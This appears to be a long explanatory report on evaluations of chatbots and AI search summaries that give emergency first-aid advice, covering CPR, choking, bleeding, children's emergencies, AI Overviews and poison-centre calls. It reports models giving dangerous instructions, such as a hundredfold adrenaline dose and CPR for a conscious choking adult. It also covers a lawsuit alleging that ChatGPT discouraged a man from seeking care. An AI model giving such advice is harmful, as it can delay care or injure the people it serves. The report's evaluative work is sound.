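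The chatbots faced simulations and the dispatchers faced real people, so comparing the first row of the table with the last doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot also gives better instructions than a dispatcher. The general models may be out of date too. The university identifies them only by brand, but Mixtral is a model family from 2023 and 2024.

The Copenhagen trial is a reason for caution about whether ChatCPR will help in practice. Software in that trial also did better than dispatchers at part of their job, but showing them its alerts made no clear difference. ChatCPR's developers describe their study as a proof of concept, want trials in real conditions, and see the tool as a complement to dispatchers. The Safar Center, where three of the investigators work, has been less cautious and put ChatCPR on a timeline of CPR breakthroughs that begins with the first successful chest compressions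 in 1903.

### Heart attacks: what counts as harmful?

*Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* (Lv, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the newest models in any of these tests. In June 2026 the researchers put 25 questions about heart attacks to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5. Two cardiologists, who did not know which model had written each reply, compared the replies with American and European guidelines. They rated 56 of the 75 replies correct, 10 incomplete, 5 incorrect and 4 potentially harmful.

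The incorrect replies included a claim that aspirin dissolves blood clots. Aspirin helps stop clots from growing, but someone who believed the wrong explanation would still take the same tablet.

The four harmful replies look more worrying because all of them answered first-aid questions. Three of the 25 questions ask what to do during a heart attack, and they produced nine replies, so nearly half of the first-aid replies were apparently harmful. According to Lv and colleagues, the models added instructions for severe bleeding, spinal injuries, choking and anaphylaxis, which could distract someone from calling an ambulance and keeping the patient at rest.

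But one of those three questions, the only one of the 25 that doesn't mention a heart attack, asks only how relatives or bystanders can help until the ambulance comes. The researchers say they submitted the questions word for word, each in a new chat and without context. A model given this question that way could not have known what was wrong with the patient, so advice on bleeding, choking and allergic reactions would have been sensible. However, the researchers also say they applied the keyword "heart attack" to all the questions, so it isn't certain what the models saw. If the models saw only the printed question, the test probably caused most of the superfluous advice.

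### Choking and severe bleeding

Whether a reply about choking is correct depends on which guideline is used and its date. For example, a reply might tell a parent to give abdominal thrusts to a choking two-year-old. Bushuven and colleagues listed this as the expected advice in 2023. Under the American guidance of October 2025, the reply omits the back blows that should come first. HandsOnAid counts the advice as one of its twelve dangerous errors, because the Australian and New Zealand guidelines follow back blows with chest thrusts at every age. Even a reply that followed the current American sequence perfectly could score at most 1 out of 5 on HandsOnAid.

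Choking was also the only topic on which any of the replies in Kular and Kumar's study fully followed the guideline. They published in August 2025 and used the American guidance of 2020. Two months later, the correct first aid for a choking child changed. A model that had learned the old answer would now give outdated advice, and its developer could not tell this from the published score.

The model in HandsOnAid made a cruder mistake when it instructed the rescuer of a conscious, choking adult to begin CPR immediately, without trying back blows. The model was Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, which the researchers had trained further on a set of first-aid questions and answers. Of the 4,441 answers in that set, 41 mentioned abdominal thrusts, 11 mentioned back blows and one mentioned chest thrusts.

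People are not reliable on choking either. *Medical Students' Knowledge and Adherence to Paediatric Choking Rescue Manoeuvre Guidelines* reports that when 290 medical students were asked what to do first for a choking three-year-old who could not cough effectively, 44.8% chose back blows and 23.4% chose abdominal thrusts. A bystander with no training may know even less, so an imperfect answer from a chatbot could still be an improvement, unless it tells the rescuer to go straight to chest compressions.

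The bleeding question in HandsOnAid describes a forearm wound whose bleeding has not slowed after ten minutes of firm pressure. The reference answer is to apply a tourniquet 5 to 7 centimetres above the wound. The model advised another 10 to 20 minutes of pressure, then more pressure if that failed, and CPR if the person fainted or showed signs of shock. All four judges marked this answer as dangerous. The CPR advice is also wrong, since someone in shock from blood loss may still be awake with a beating heart. Only five of the training answers mentioned a tourniquet, and none specified where to put it.

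The best version of this model scored 2.51 out of 5 overall, and no judge gave any of its answers full marks. A medical professional who scored 40 answers from four versions of the system reached similar results. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the model is not ready for emergency use. Its failures matter to anyone building an offline assistant, but they are weak evidence about the much larger models behind the main chatbots.

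### Burns, overdoses and seizures

Chatbots do well on minor burns, the easiest of these tests. *A Comparison of Large Language Models on First Aid Treatment* (Stevens, McCuskey and colleagues, 2025) compared six chatbots' advice with the American Burn Association's. All six said to use cool but not cold water, avoid ice and butter, and cover the burn with a sterile bandage. ChatGPT did not mention removing rings and clothing, though a ring can cut off the blood supply to a burned finger as it swells. Gemini did not list burns over major joints as a reason to see a doctor. The researchers do not name the versions they tested.

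A stricter checklist might have found more gaps. In HandsOnAid, for example, a complete answer about a burn includes advice to cool it for 20 minutes. Serious burns would also be a harder test, because the patient may need an ambulance as well as cool water.

West and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. Both models recognised every emergency and advised the right level of care. Claude scored 2.0 and GPT-4o scored 1.5 for the accuracy of their first-aid instructions, on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o omitted naloxone for the overdose and was vague about taking shelter after a lightning strike.

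This test was easier than real use. The researchers told both models to answer as experts in first aid and emergency medicine, and asked separately for the diagnosis, the first aid and when to get help. A person in an emergency is unlikely to do any of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the first drafts of the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage, and one researcher did all the scoring.

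Seizures are the biggest gap in the evidence. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*, a review from September 2026, includes a test of ChatGPT-3.5 on 378 common questions about epilepsy and five requests for emotional support. This test of general knowledge in a 2022 model provides little evidence about whether a current system would tell a bystander to time the seizure, put nothing in the person's mouth, and check their breathing once the shaking stops. The breathing check is easy to leave out, but it is the step that would reveal a cardiac arrest that began with seizure-like movements.

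### Emergencies in children

Kular and Kumar reported the worst headline figure of the recent studies. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 13 questions about resuscitating children, using two devices, and got 52 replies. Only three (5.77%) fully followed the American guidelines, and five covered everything the question asked for.

Some of the errors were serious. One GPT-4o reply gave the dose of adrenaline in cardiac arrest as 1 milligram per kilogram, a hundred times the correct amount. Three of the four replies about children who have a pulse but are not breathing properly gave a rescue-breath rate that the 2020 guidelines had replaced.

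But few parents would ask most of these questions. One is about the "pediatric chain of survival guidelines for in-hospital settings", and another is about the procedure that health professionals follow when two or more rescuers are present. Parents don't give adrenaline drips, so a mistake about one would not affect what they do. The raters also marked a reply about firm surfaces for CPR as superficial because it did not mention the setting that stiffens a hospital mattress. The 5.77% therefore measures how well two models reproduced a professional guideline, which is much harder than telling a parent what to do.

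More usefully, Kular and Kumar found that GPT-4o's replies to the same questions varied between the two devices, with only slight to fair agreement between the scores. When asked about choking, it gave one complete reply and one that didn't warn against feeling blindly in the child's mouth, which can push the object further down. The University of Calgary (2025) says rescuers should remove only an object they can see. A study that asked each question once could have recorded either result.

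Answers about children can be unsafe even when the question sounds simple. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a GPT-4o reply to a parent who said their child had swallowed a penny. It advised calling the paediatrician and watching the child for symptoms. The reviewers objected that the child might have swallowed a button battery instead. A button battery can burn through a child's gullet within hours, so watching and waiting could be fatal.

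Another reply, about clearing mucus from a child's throat, suggested soup or herbal tea without asking the child's age, though neither is safe for a young baby. Both replies would be reasonable for most parents who ask. The raters judged them by the worst case that fits the question, which is stricter than using a guideline checklist but closer to how a careful nurse thinks. They also criticised advice to shake an object out of a child's ear because somebody might shake a baby, which is possible but far less likely than somebody mistaking a battery for a coin.

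### Which errors remain

The failures that made headlines in 2023 have mostly disappeared. None of the tests from 2025 and 2026 describes a chatbot answering a question about CPR with a radio station. Only 35% of the instructional answers in the voice-assistant test gave the rate for chest compressions, whereas the general models in the ChatCPR study averaged 90% on the basic steps. The tests differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Advice to call for help has also improved in obvious emergencies, but models still don't give it reliably in cases such as the worsening asthma attack in the Mount Sinai study.

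General models still leave out finer steps that make CPR more effective, and their answers can change when someone asks the same question again. They may not account for the patient's age, and they may also give outdated advice. It is unclear whether current models reflect the October 2025 changes, but testing them with a few dozen queries about choking and infant CPR could largely settle the question.

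The published tests also lag behind model releases. Salvi and colleagues had access to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than any model Lv and colleagues tested, but used them only as judges and did not ask them the 41 questions. The judges caught every dangerous instruction the researchers had planted, but they had been given the correct answer, which someone asking about a choking child would not have.

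## What does web search add to the answer, and what does it get wrong?

A system that searches the web can have an advantage like the one those judges had, because the model can read a page with the correct answer before it replies. The page may be newer than the model's training text, so a model that learned the old choking sequence could still give the new one. Search can also find local details, such as the number of the nearest poison centre. If the reply names its sources, a developer can trace an error to a particular page.

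All of this depends on the system finding the right page and using it properly.

### From the message to the summary

The system first turns the message about the father into a search query. If it shortens the message to "causes of snoring noises", the results will be about sleep because the query leaves out his collapse.

The search engine then ranks pages higher if they match the query and come from sites it rates as trustworthy, but these pages can still be out of date or written for another country.

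Next, the system selects passages from the top pages. A passage can lose its meaning when it is separated from the rest of the page. In 2021, a Google search about what to do after a seizure returned an extract that listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The extract came from a University of Utah Health page that listed these as things not to do. Google had copied the items but left out the words "do not".

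Finally, a language model summarizes the passages. It can drop a condition, mix steps from two guidelines or add a claim that none of the pages contains. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* mentions SourceCheckup, an evaluation that found that the sources cited in many AI-generated medical answers did not fully support them. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study with a similar finding about Google's AI summaries.

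### What Google's extracts left out in 2022 and 2023

Before Google had AI summaries, it answered many questions with an extract from a web page, shown above the other results. In *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) tested these extracts between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023. They ran ten searches, combining "what to do" and "how to help" with each of bleeding, chest pain, choking, not breathing and seizure, and set the search region to the United Kingdom. For each search, they collected the main extract and up to ten more from the "People also ask" box below it.

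They discarded 66 of the 98 results, mainly because these did not answer the question. "How to help not breathing", one of the two searches closest to the father's case, produced no usable results. After removing duplicates, they compared the remaining 27 extracts, and the page behind each one, with the 2020 international Red Cross guidelines. For each emergency, they calculated the share of extracts that covered each recommended step, then averaged these shares across the steps. The table gives the lowest and highest averages.

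| | Google's extracts | Pages they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Steps covered fully | 0% (choking) to 19.5% (seizure) | 16.7% (chest pain) to 47.6% (bleeding) |
| Steps covered at least partly | 10% (chest pain) to 25% (not breathing) | 26.7% (chest pain) to 60% (choking) |
| Told the reader to call an emergency number | 3 of 27 | 22 of 27 |

A whole page covers more steps than a short quotation, so some of this gap was unavoidable. The missing phone numbers are harder to excuse, because "call 999" takes up almost no space. Someone in a hurry may also read only the extract, and Google sometimes read extracts aloud to people who searched by voice.

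Birkun and Gautam also found that 18 of the 27 extracts contained advice that contradicted the guidelines or was unsuitable for an untrained person. Some was plainly bad, such as baking soda or hot drinks for chest pain. But the 18 also include extracts with advice to roll someone onto their side during a seizure, which the US CDC recommends in *First Aid for Seizures*. The share of extracts that could have hurt someone was therefore probably lower than two thirds.

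Birkun and Gautam suggest that the extracts left out so much because Google's software copied a single passage and could not gather the important steps from across the page. A language model can gather them, so AI summaries should not have the same problem.

### Bing's advice in three countries

*Dataset of analysis of the new Bing chatbot's advice* (Birkun and Gautam, 2024) describes an early test of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which combined a language model with web search. From 10 to 12 May 2023, the two researchers asked it "heart attack what to do" 20 times each from Banjul in the Gambia, Delhi and Washington DC.

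Every reply contained some first-aid guidance, but on average only 7.3% of the replies for India and 16.8% of those for the United States fully covered a given checklist step. The replies often left out starting CPR if the person became unresponsive and was breathing abnormally. Advice went against the guidelines in 45% of the replies for India and 25% of those for each of the Gambia and the United States. With 20 replies per country, that is nine replies against five, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease* (Santos, Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues, 2025) mentions wrong emergency numbers and advice to open windows among the errors. A wrong number can delay the ambulance, while opening a window does little harm.

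The 25% and 45% are the shares of replies that added bad advice. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* wrongly reports them as the shares that omitted key steps. Omissions were much more common.

Both studies show how a search-based answer can fail, but the products they tested have since changed too much for the percentages to apply to current versions.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

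Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Search Engine Journal reports that Ahrefs, a search analytics company, analyzed 146 million results pages and found that 44.1% of medical searches produced an Overview, more than double the rate for searches in general.

In January, an investigation reported in The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) found that some Google AI Overviews gave false and misleading health information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which a specialist charity called "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous. Others gave advice on psychosis and eating disorders that could lead people to avoid seeking help, according to the mental health charity Mind. The newspaper also found that repeating a search could produce a different summary, drawn from different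 sources.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the "vast majority" of Overviews are factual and helpful, and that they are about as accurate as its other search features, including the quoted extracts. That last comparison is not very reassuring for first aid, given how the extracts did in 2023, although they may have improved since. The Guardian's investigation can't give an error rate, because journalists chose which searches to try and which results to report. Its examples were also about long-term illness, mental health and screening, where a reader usually has time to check the advice.

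Google removed its AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range for liver tests. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), those summaries had given ranges without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity, and Google removed them only for specific search phrases. Removing summaries phrase by phrase would not work for emergencies, because people describe a collapse in too many ways to list in advance.

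*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a February Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, says that medical Overviews showed no disclaimer at first. Readers saw one only if they clicked "Show more" and reached the end of the longer text, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. It told them to consult a professional for medical advice and warned that AI responses may include mistakes. Google did not deny this, but said that Overviews often recommend medical attention in the summary itself when appropriate.

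Patient advocates want the disclaimer at the top, in the same size as the rest of the text, which makes sense for a question about diet during cancer treatment. For the father's child, a general warning at the top would only delay the instruction to call 999, and "consult a professional" doesn't convey that the need is immediate. If Google's summaries do recommend urgent care when it is needed, that helps more in an emergency than any disclaimer.

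Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, ran more than 2,600 searches from child accounts and analysed over 2,100 AI responses. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*, reports that the non-profit rated Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children, partly because they mishandled queries about mental health crises. Google disputes the findings.

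### When search sends too many people for help

AI search can also make people worry about harmless things. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says that calls to French poison centres rose after Google launched AI Overviews in France on 23 July. In July and August, they rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. By November, Marseille was receiving 140% more calls than before. People were calling about a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it.

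Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, says that in at least half of the calls, people mention consulting Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologise for ringing about something that seems minor, but explain that an AI answer had frightened them and given them the number. Calls to the centre have at times more than doubled, so these callers could account for the whole increase. Some of them would have called anyway, and the figures don't separate AI Overviews from chatbots, but the timing and the callers' explanations make AI answers the most likely cause of the increase.

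These referrals could do more harm than patients with minor complaints do in emergency departments, where they cause small delays. One clinician answers the Marseille service's single phone line at night, and hospital doctors also call that line when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. Nurses in Paris take calls about yoghurt as well as overdoses of Doliprane, a French brand of paracetamol. The person who has been taking extra paracetamol for toothache needs this kind of service, and may now have to wait for it.

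The centres are considering improving the information on their websites and adding a recorded message that asks people without symptoms to call back during office hours. Belgian centres have already changed their websites, but it is too early to know whether that helped. The French centres also want AI systems to stop recommending a call in every case. A doctor wrote to Google, Mistral and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude about this, but had received no reply when AFP published its report.

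Poison centres can count unnecessary calls, but they have no record of someone who doesn't call because an AI summary wrongly reassured them about a real poisoning. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that this is a general problem, because harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Developers who look only at call figures could therefore decide to refer fewer people, even if missed poisonings were also increasing.

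### Outdated pages and the choking test

Choking is a good test of whether search brings a reply up to date, because many American pages published before October 2025 still start with abdominal thrusts instead of back blows. These pages have had years to gain links and visits, which help a page rank well.

The test has to use an American location. The British order did not change, so a British search could retrieve a ten-year-old page and still produce the right answer.

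An earlier study offers a design to copy. On 4 April 2023, Birkun and Gautam, who also ran the heart attack study, asked Bing "What to do if someone is choking?" 20 times with the region set to the United Kingdom. They scored both the replies and the pages Bing cited against an eight-item checklist (*Dataset of analysis of the new Bing chatbot responses to queries*, 2024). Scoring both would show where an error began. If a reply and the page it cites both start with abdominal thrusts, the search found an outdated page. If the page starts with back blows but the reply does not, the reply probably came from the model's training instead. The checklist would need updating, because it draws on guidelines from 2015, 2020 and 2021.

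Excluding pages older than a chosen date is an unreliable way to remove outdated advice. The date on a page often shows when somebody last edited it, not when anyone last checked the medical content, so a blog post from 2026 may repeat guidance from 2020. A strict date filter would also remove good older pages on subjects where the advice has not changed, such as cooling a burn. Filtering by guideline would be safer. For choking, for example, the system would use only pages that a person has checked against the 2025 sequence. Staff would need time to check the pages and would have to repeat the work whenever the guidelines change.

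### The wrong country's emergency number

All three Google extracts with advice to call for help gave the American number, 911, although the searches were set to the United Kingdom. Of the 22 source pages that gave a number, 14 gave 911, seven gave the British 999 and one gave 111, New Zealand's emergency number. In England, 111 is the non-emergency health line, so a caller would reach the wrong service. Some phones and networks redirect foreign emergency numbers, but callers should not have to rely on this.

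The system can avoid this error by having ordinary software look up the user's country in a table and insert the right number, rather than copying one from a web page. The lookup can still fail if the user has turned off location sharing or uses a private network that makes the phone appear to be abroad. It also locates the user, not the patient, so a daughter whose mother is having a stroke in another country would get the wrong number. Putting the country beside the number, as in "999 (UK)", would at least let her notice the problem. She would then need a full international number for the emergency service where her mother lives, because dialling that country's short emergency number from abroad won't reach it.

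If an answer system corrects only the emergency number on an American page, a British user could see 999 above American first-aid instructions and then hear different instructions from the dispatcher.

### Sources that conflict, and subjects with few sources

A summary that combines several good pages can be worse than any one of them. If someone collapses in bed, a model that merges the British and American advice might tell the rescuer to start compressions immediately and then move the patient to the floor. Each instruction has a reputable source, but following both could interrupt CPR while the rescuer struggles to move the patient.

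One remedy is to restrict the search to approved sources. This would exclude most of the worst material, and commercial sites were the most common source of Google's extracts in 2023. But if the approved sources included both the Red Cross and the CDC, they would still give conflicting advice on turning someone during a seizure. The system therefore also needs a rule for choosing between approved sources, such as using only one guideline for each country.

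Limiting search to a short list of approved sites also leaves gaps. Suppose a toddler has eaten berries from an unusual garden plant. The approved sites may not mention the plant, while an open search finds a gardening blog, a shop and a forum post from a parent whose child ate the berries and was fine. With so few pages, one confident mistake can make up most of what the model reads. The problem is probably worse in languages with less medical material online.

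When the approved list has nothing on the plant, the system should not treat that as evidence that the plant is harmless. Sending the parent to a poison centre is reasonable here, because the plant is unknown and the child has already eaten it. The French centres' difficulties come from questions that a good page could have answered, so more pages on common harmless exposures would help free the line for this parent.

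### A panel written in advance

In their study of Google's extracts, Birkun and Gautam proposed that search companies stop generating first-aid answers from assorted web pages and instead show instructions from a single collection written by experts, in partnership with a body such as the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation. AI would translate the instructions, add the local emergency number and perhaps show the nearest defibrillator, but it would not write the medical content.

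A fixed panel of this kind removes several of the failures because it doesn't change when someone repeats the search, it can't lose a "do not", and experts can check every word before anyone sees it. HeartBot, a chatbot that teaches people about heart attacks, works on a similar principle. *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* explains that HeartBot's developers wrote the messages by hand and cardiovascular experts tested the content, so that they had full control over what people read. HeartBot doesn't guide people through a heart attack, so it shows that the approach is practical but not that it works in an emergency.

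The main difficulty is choosing the right panel. The father's child doesn't write "cardiac arrest", and software that matches "snoring" to a panel on sleep would fail as badly as a poor search. A wrong panel may even be more dangerous than a vague summary because it looks official. If the father's arrest began with jerking movements, a seizure panel without a breathing check could lead his child to wait beside him. Each panel therefore needs a first line that covers the most dangerous alternative, such as what to do if the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

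Panels also can't cover every combination of circumstances. A standard choking panel may not mention that someone in late pregnancy needs chest thrusts instead of abdominal thrusts. The model would also still have to detect less obvious emergencies, such as "been taking extra paracetamol for my tooth", which no panel title matches.

An outdated panel would give the same wrong advice to everyone. Any company that adopted panels before October 2025 would have had to replace its American choking panel as soon as the new guideline came out. A single global text would also conflict with some dispatchers' instructions, because national guidelines still differ. National versions would solve that, but would mean more texts to maintain and translate.

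Panels are most useful for the few emergencies where minutes matter and the steps are well established, such as cardiac arrest, choking and severe bleeding. Web search adds more for a rare poisoning or an unusual combination of symptoms.

### Showing instructions before the search ends

Search also delays the answer. A five-second wait before the first words appear would take up 2% to 3% of the three to five minutes that matter most in cardiac arrest. A rescuer could do eight to ten compressions in those five seconds at the recommended rate. That is less than the half minute it takes to answer a question, but a system that runs several searches one after another could add a much longer delay. A frightened person looking at an empty screen may also start retyping the message.

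The system can tell the father's child to call 999 and show the first steps of CPR immediately, without searching the web, then add details when the search finishes. The first text could come from a panel or from the model's training. A panel is safer, because a model writing without search may give outdated instructions, such as the two-finger technique for babies.

To give instructions before searching, the system must recognise a possible emergency from the message alone. It will sometimes show an urgent warning to a student revising for an exam, who can ignore it. The more serious risk is that the search results contradict instructions the rescuer is already following. Developers can reduce that risk by basing the first instructions and the later answer on the same guideline, and by keeping the first instructions in place on the screen. If the search reveals a real mistake, the system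 should state the correction plainly, because a rescuer who is doing compressions is unlikely to notice that a line of text has changed.

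## What should the reply say first, and can people act on it?

A reply can appear immediately and match the current guideline but still fail, because the reader has to find the instruction, believe it and carry it out. Most of the tests described so far assess only the reply's text. One large randomised trial also recorded what people decided after using a chatbot.

### What 1,298 people did with a chatbot's help

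Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Participants read a scenario written as though it were happening to them, such as being a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the plausible conditions.

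The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before replying) or a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in at most 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right disposition about as often.

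In an emergency, the disposition (what care to seek) matters more than the diagnosis, and the gap between the models and their users is smaller for disposition. For Llama 3, chance could explain that gap. The scoring was strict, since a participant who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance was marked wrong. But people in all four groups tended to pick less urgent care than the doctors had, so a system can't rely on a worried reader to choose more urgent care when in doubt.

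In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji concludes from this trial and the ChatGPT Health study that patients should not use public models for diagnosis or triage. On triage, the trial supports the narrower conclusion that models from 2024 didn't help people choose where to go, but didn't make the choice measurably worse than a web search did.

Newer models would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, without a user involved. Bean and colleagues doubt that this improvement would carry over to people using the models, and the trial would have to be repeated to find out. The participants were calm and were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone in a real emergency will read less carefully, but may describe their own pain better than the participants could describe symptoms they had only read about.

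### Where the exchange broke down

Given the full scenario, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but they did so in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. The participants then named one in at most about a third of cases. This second drop is larger than the first, so improving what people type would fix less than half of the problem.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steers a model towards discussing stress.

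The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain.

Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person advised to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the detail a doctor would ask about first, so the advice was less inconsistent than Bean and colleagues suggest. GPT-4o should still have asked the other person about this, and a severe headache with a stiff neck was reason enough to send both people to emergency care.

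On average, 2.21 possible conditions came up in each conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. A reply that offers fainting, a seizure and cardiac arrest as possible explanations would likewise leave the father's child to choose among them, and the child would want to believe he had fainted.

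Developers could easily miss this problem, because it largely disappears when a language model plays the patient. In Bean and colleagues' simulations, the model patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### Following instructions on a manikin

Unlike choosing where to go, CPR is a physical skill, and most people have never used it. The obvious way to test a chatbot's coaching is to have untrained people follow it on a manikin that records their compressions. Researchers have tested human dispatchers and phone apps this way, but evidence for language models is scarce. *Digital therapeutics into geriatric cardiovascular emergency care*, a 2026 review, describes voice guidance from systems such as GPT-4o as effective in simulations but of unclear value in chaotic real emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence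 in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* found 15 relevant publications from 2019 to 2025, and in all but one the AI was a proof of concept that was not used in actual training.

ChatCPR doesn't fill the gap, because its developers have yet to test whether people find it easy to follow, according to UC San Diego.

The closest trial tested an ordinary smartphone app. Vallianatou, Kapadohos and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Smartphone Guidance Improves Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Performance*, randomised 204 adults in Greece and reported better CPR with the app among both trained and untrained people. This shows that people can follow a phone's instructions while doing compressions. But an app made for CPR doesn't have to work out from a description like "snoring noises" that CPR is needed, and it won't put a long explanation before the first step.

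The missing experiment, testing whether people can act on a chatbot's emergency instructions, would not be hard to run. In Japan, *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol* recruited people at a shopping mall, paid each with a $10 gift card and had off-duty dispatchers coach them by phone. A Spanish pilot, *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, also scored whether callers followed each instruction, such as where to put their hands. Replacing the dispatcher with a chatbot in either design would show which of its sentences people act on.

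### A lawsuit and a Reddit post

Two 2026 reports describe people who did act on what ChatGPT told them. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July. He alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

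In his lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT-4o attributed them to something else. In KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026), he recalls that when he asked about going to the emergency room, it told him the staff would run the usual tests and were "just gonna send you back home".

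According to the complaint, as Quartz (2026) describes it, the chatbot told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. One of his doctors later blamed the clots partly on long periods of inactivity. On 13 July 2025, hours before he entered intensive care, he asked about pain in his groin, and the chatbot allegedly called the pain minor.

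These are one side's claims. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace one, and that treating chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem.

The second report, TechRadar's September column *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, has a happier ending. It retells an anonymous Reddit post about a father who kept dropping his chopsticks at dinner. His right hand was numb, his mouth looked uneven, his speech sounded odd and he briefly lost his balance. Then he seemed to recover, and the family nearly decided he was tired and should go to bed. ChatGPT replied that it sounded like a stroke or something related, and urged them to get emergency help even though he was improving.

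Neither case shows how often ChatGPT helps or harms. A man who nearly dies may sue, and a family that has a narrow escape may post about it, but someone who got sensible advice about a cold does neither. It's also impossible to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. Winters might have stayed at home anyway, and a relative of the man with the chopsticks might have called an ambulance ten minutes later.

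A single case can point to a failure or success worth testing for. The stroke had textbook symptoms, which models also recognise well in the vignette studies. The embolism reportedly developed over weeks, so no single message had to look like an emergency, and a test that uses one message per case would miss that kind of failure. The stroke reply also told the family that their reason for waiting wasn't a good one, which most checklists don't score.

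### Whether to call or act first

If an adult won't wake up, the reply should first tell the user to call emergency services on speakerphone. The call delays chest compressions by a few seconds, and it brings in a dispatcher who can correct both the chatbot's mistakes and the caller's.

For choking or spurting blood, the first action takes seconds and may be enough to keep the person alive until help comes. Someone alone with a choking toddler should start back blows while the phone dials on speaker. If anyone else is there, the reply should tell one person to call while the other acts, because people in a panic don't always think of that.

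Research gives little guidance on the order of the remaining steps. *Online training to improve BLS performance with dispatcher assistance?* notes that the best sequence of instructions and the best key words for phone CPR are still unknown. One recent trial favours plain commands. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a randomised simulation with university students from outside medicine, tested a dispatcher's script simplified to short, action-oriented prompts with some encouragement. Recognition of cardiac arrest and the start of compressions both improved, CPR quality was maintained, and the students found the task less mentally demanding. The students were listening to a person, so applying this result to text is only a reasonable guess.

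It also suggests that sympathy should wait until the child has started compressions. Opening with "I'm so sorry, this must be terrifying" adds three seconds of reading before the child does anything. Once compressions have started, the reply can say "You're doing the right thing, keep pushing."

Each instruction should have its own line, because rescuers look away from the screen to carry out a step and then have to find their place again, which is much harder in a paragraph.

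Any question in the reply should be answerable with a word or a number, such as "Does he wake up if you shout?" An open question like "Can you tell me more about his condition?" leaves a frightened person to decide what is relevant, and people in the trial were poor at that.

### Words that are easy to follow

*Large Language Models in Cardiology* reports that Bing's advice on heart attacks in 2023 read at a 10th to 12th grade level, which American pupils reach at about 15 to 18. It also found that ChatGPT-4's explanations for patients read at an 11th grade level, compared with 7th grade for hospital materials. Both models are old, but chatbots can still produce long sentences and clinical words unless developers tell them not to.

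Researchers usually calculate these levels with a formula. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Under this formula, "Begin chest compressions immediately if the person is unresponsive" scores 14, the level of a second-year university student, although it has only nine words. "If he doesn't wake up, push hard on his chest" has ten words and scores about 1. Long words are the main cause of high scores, and in first aid nearly all of them have short equivalents.

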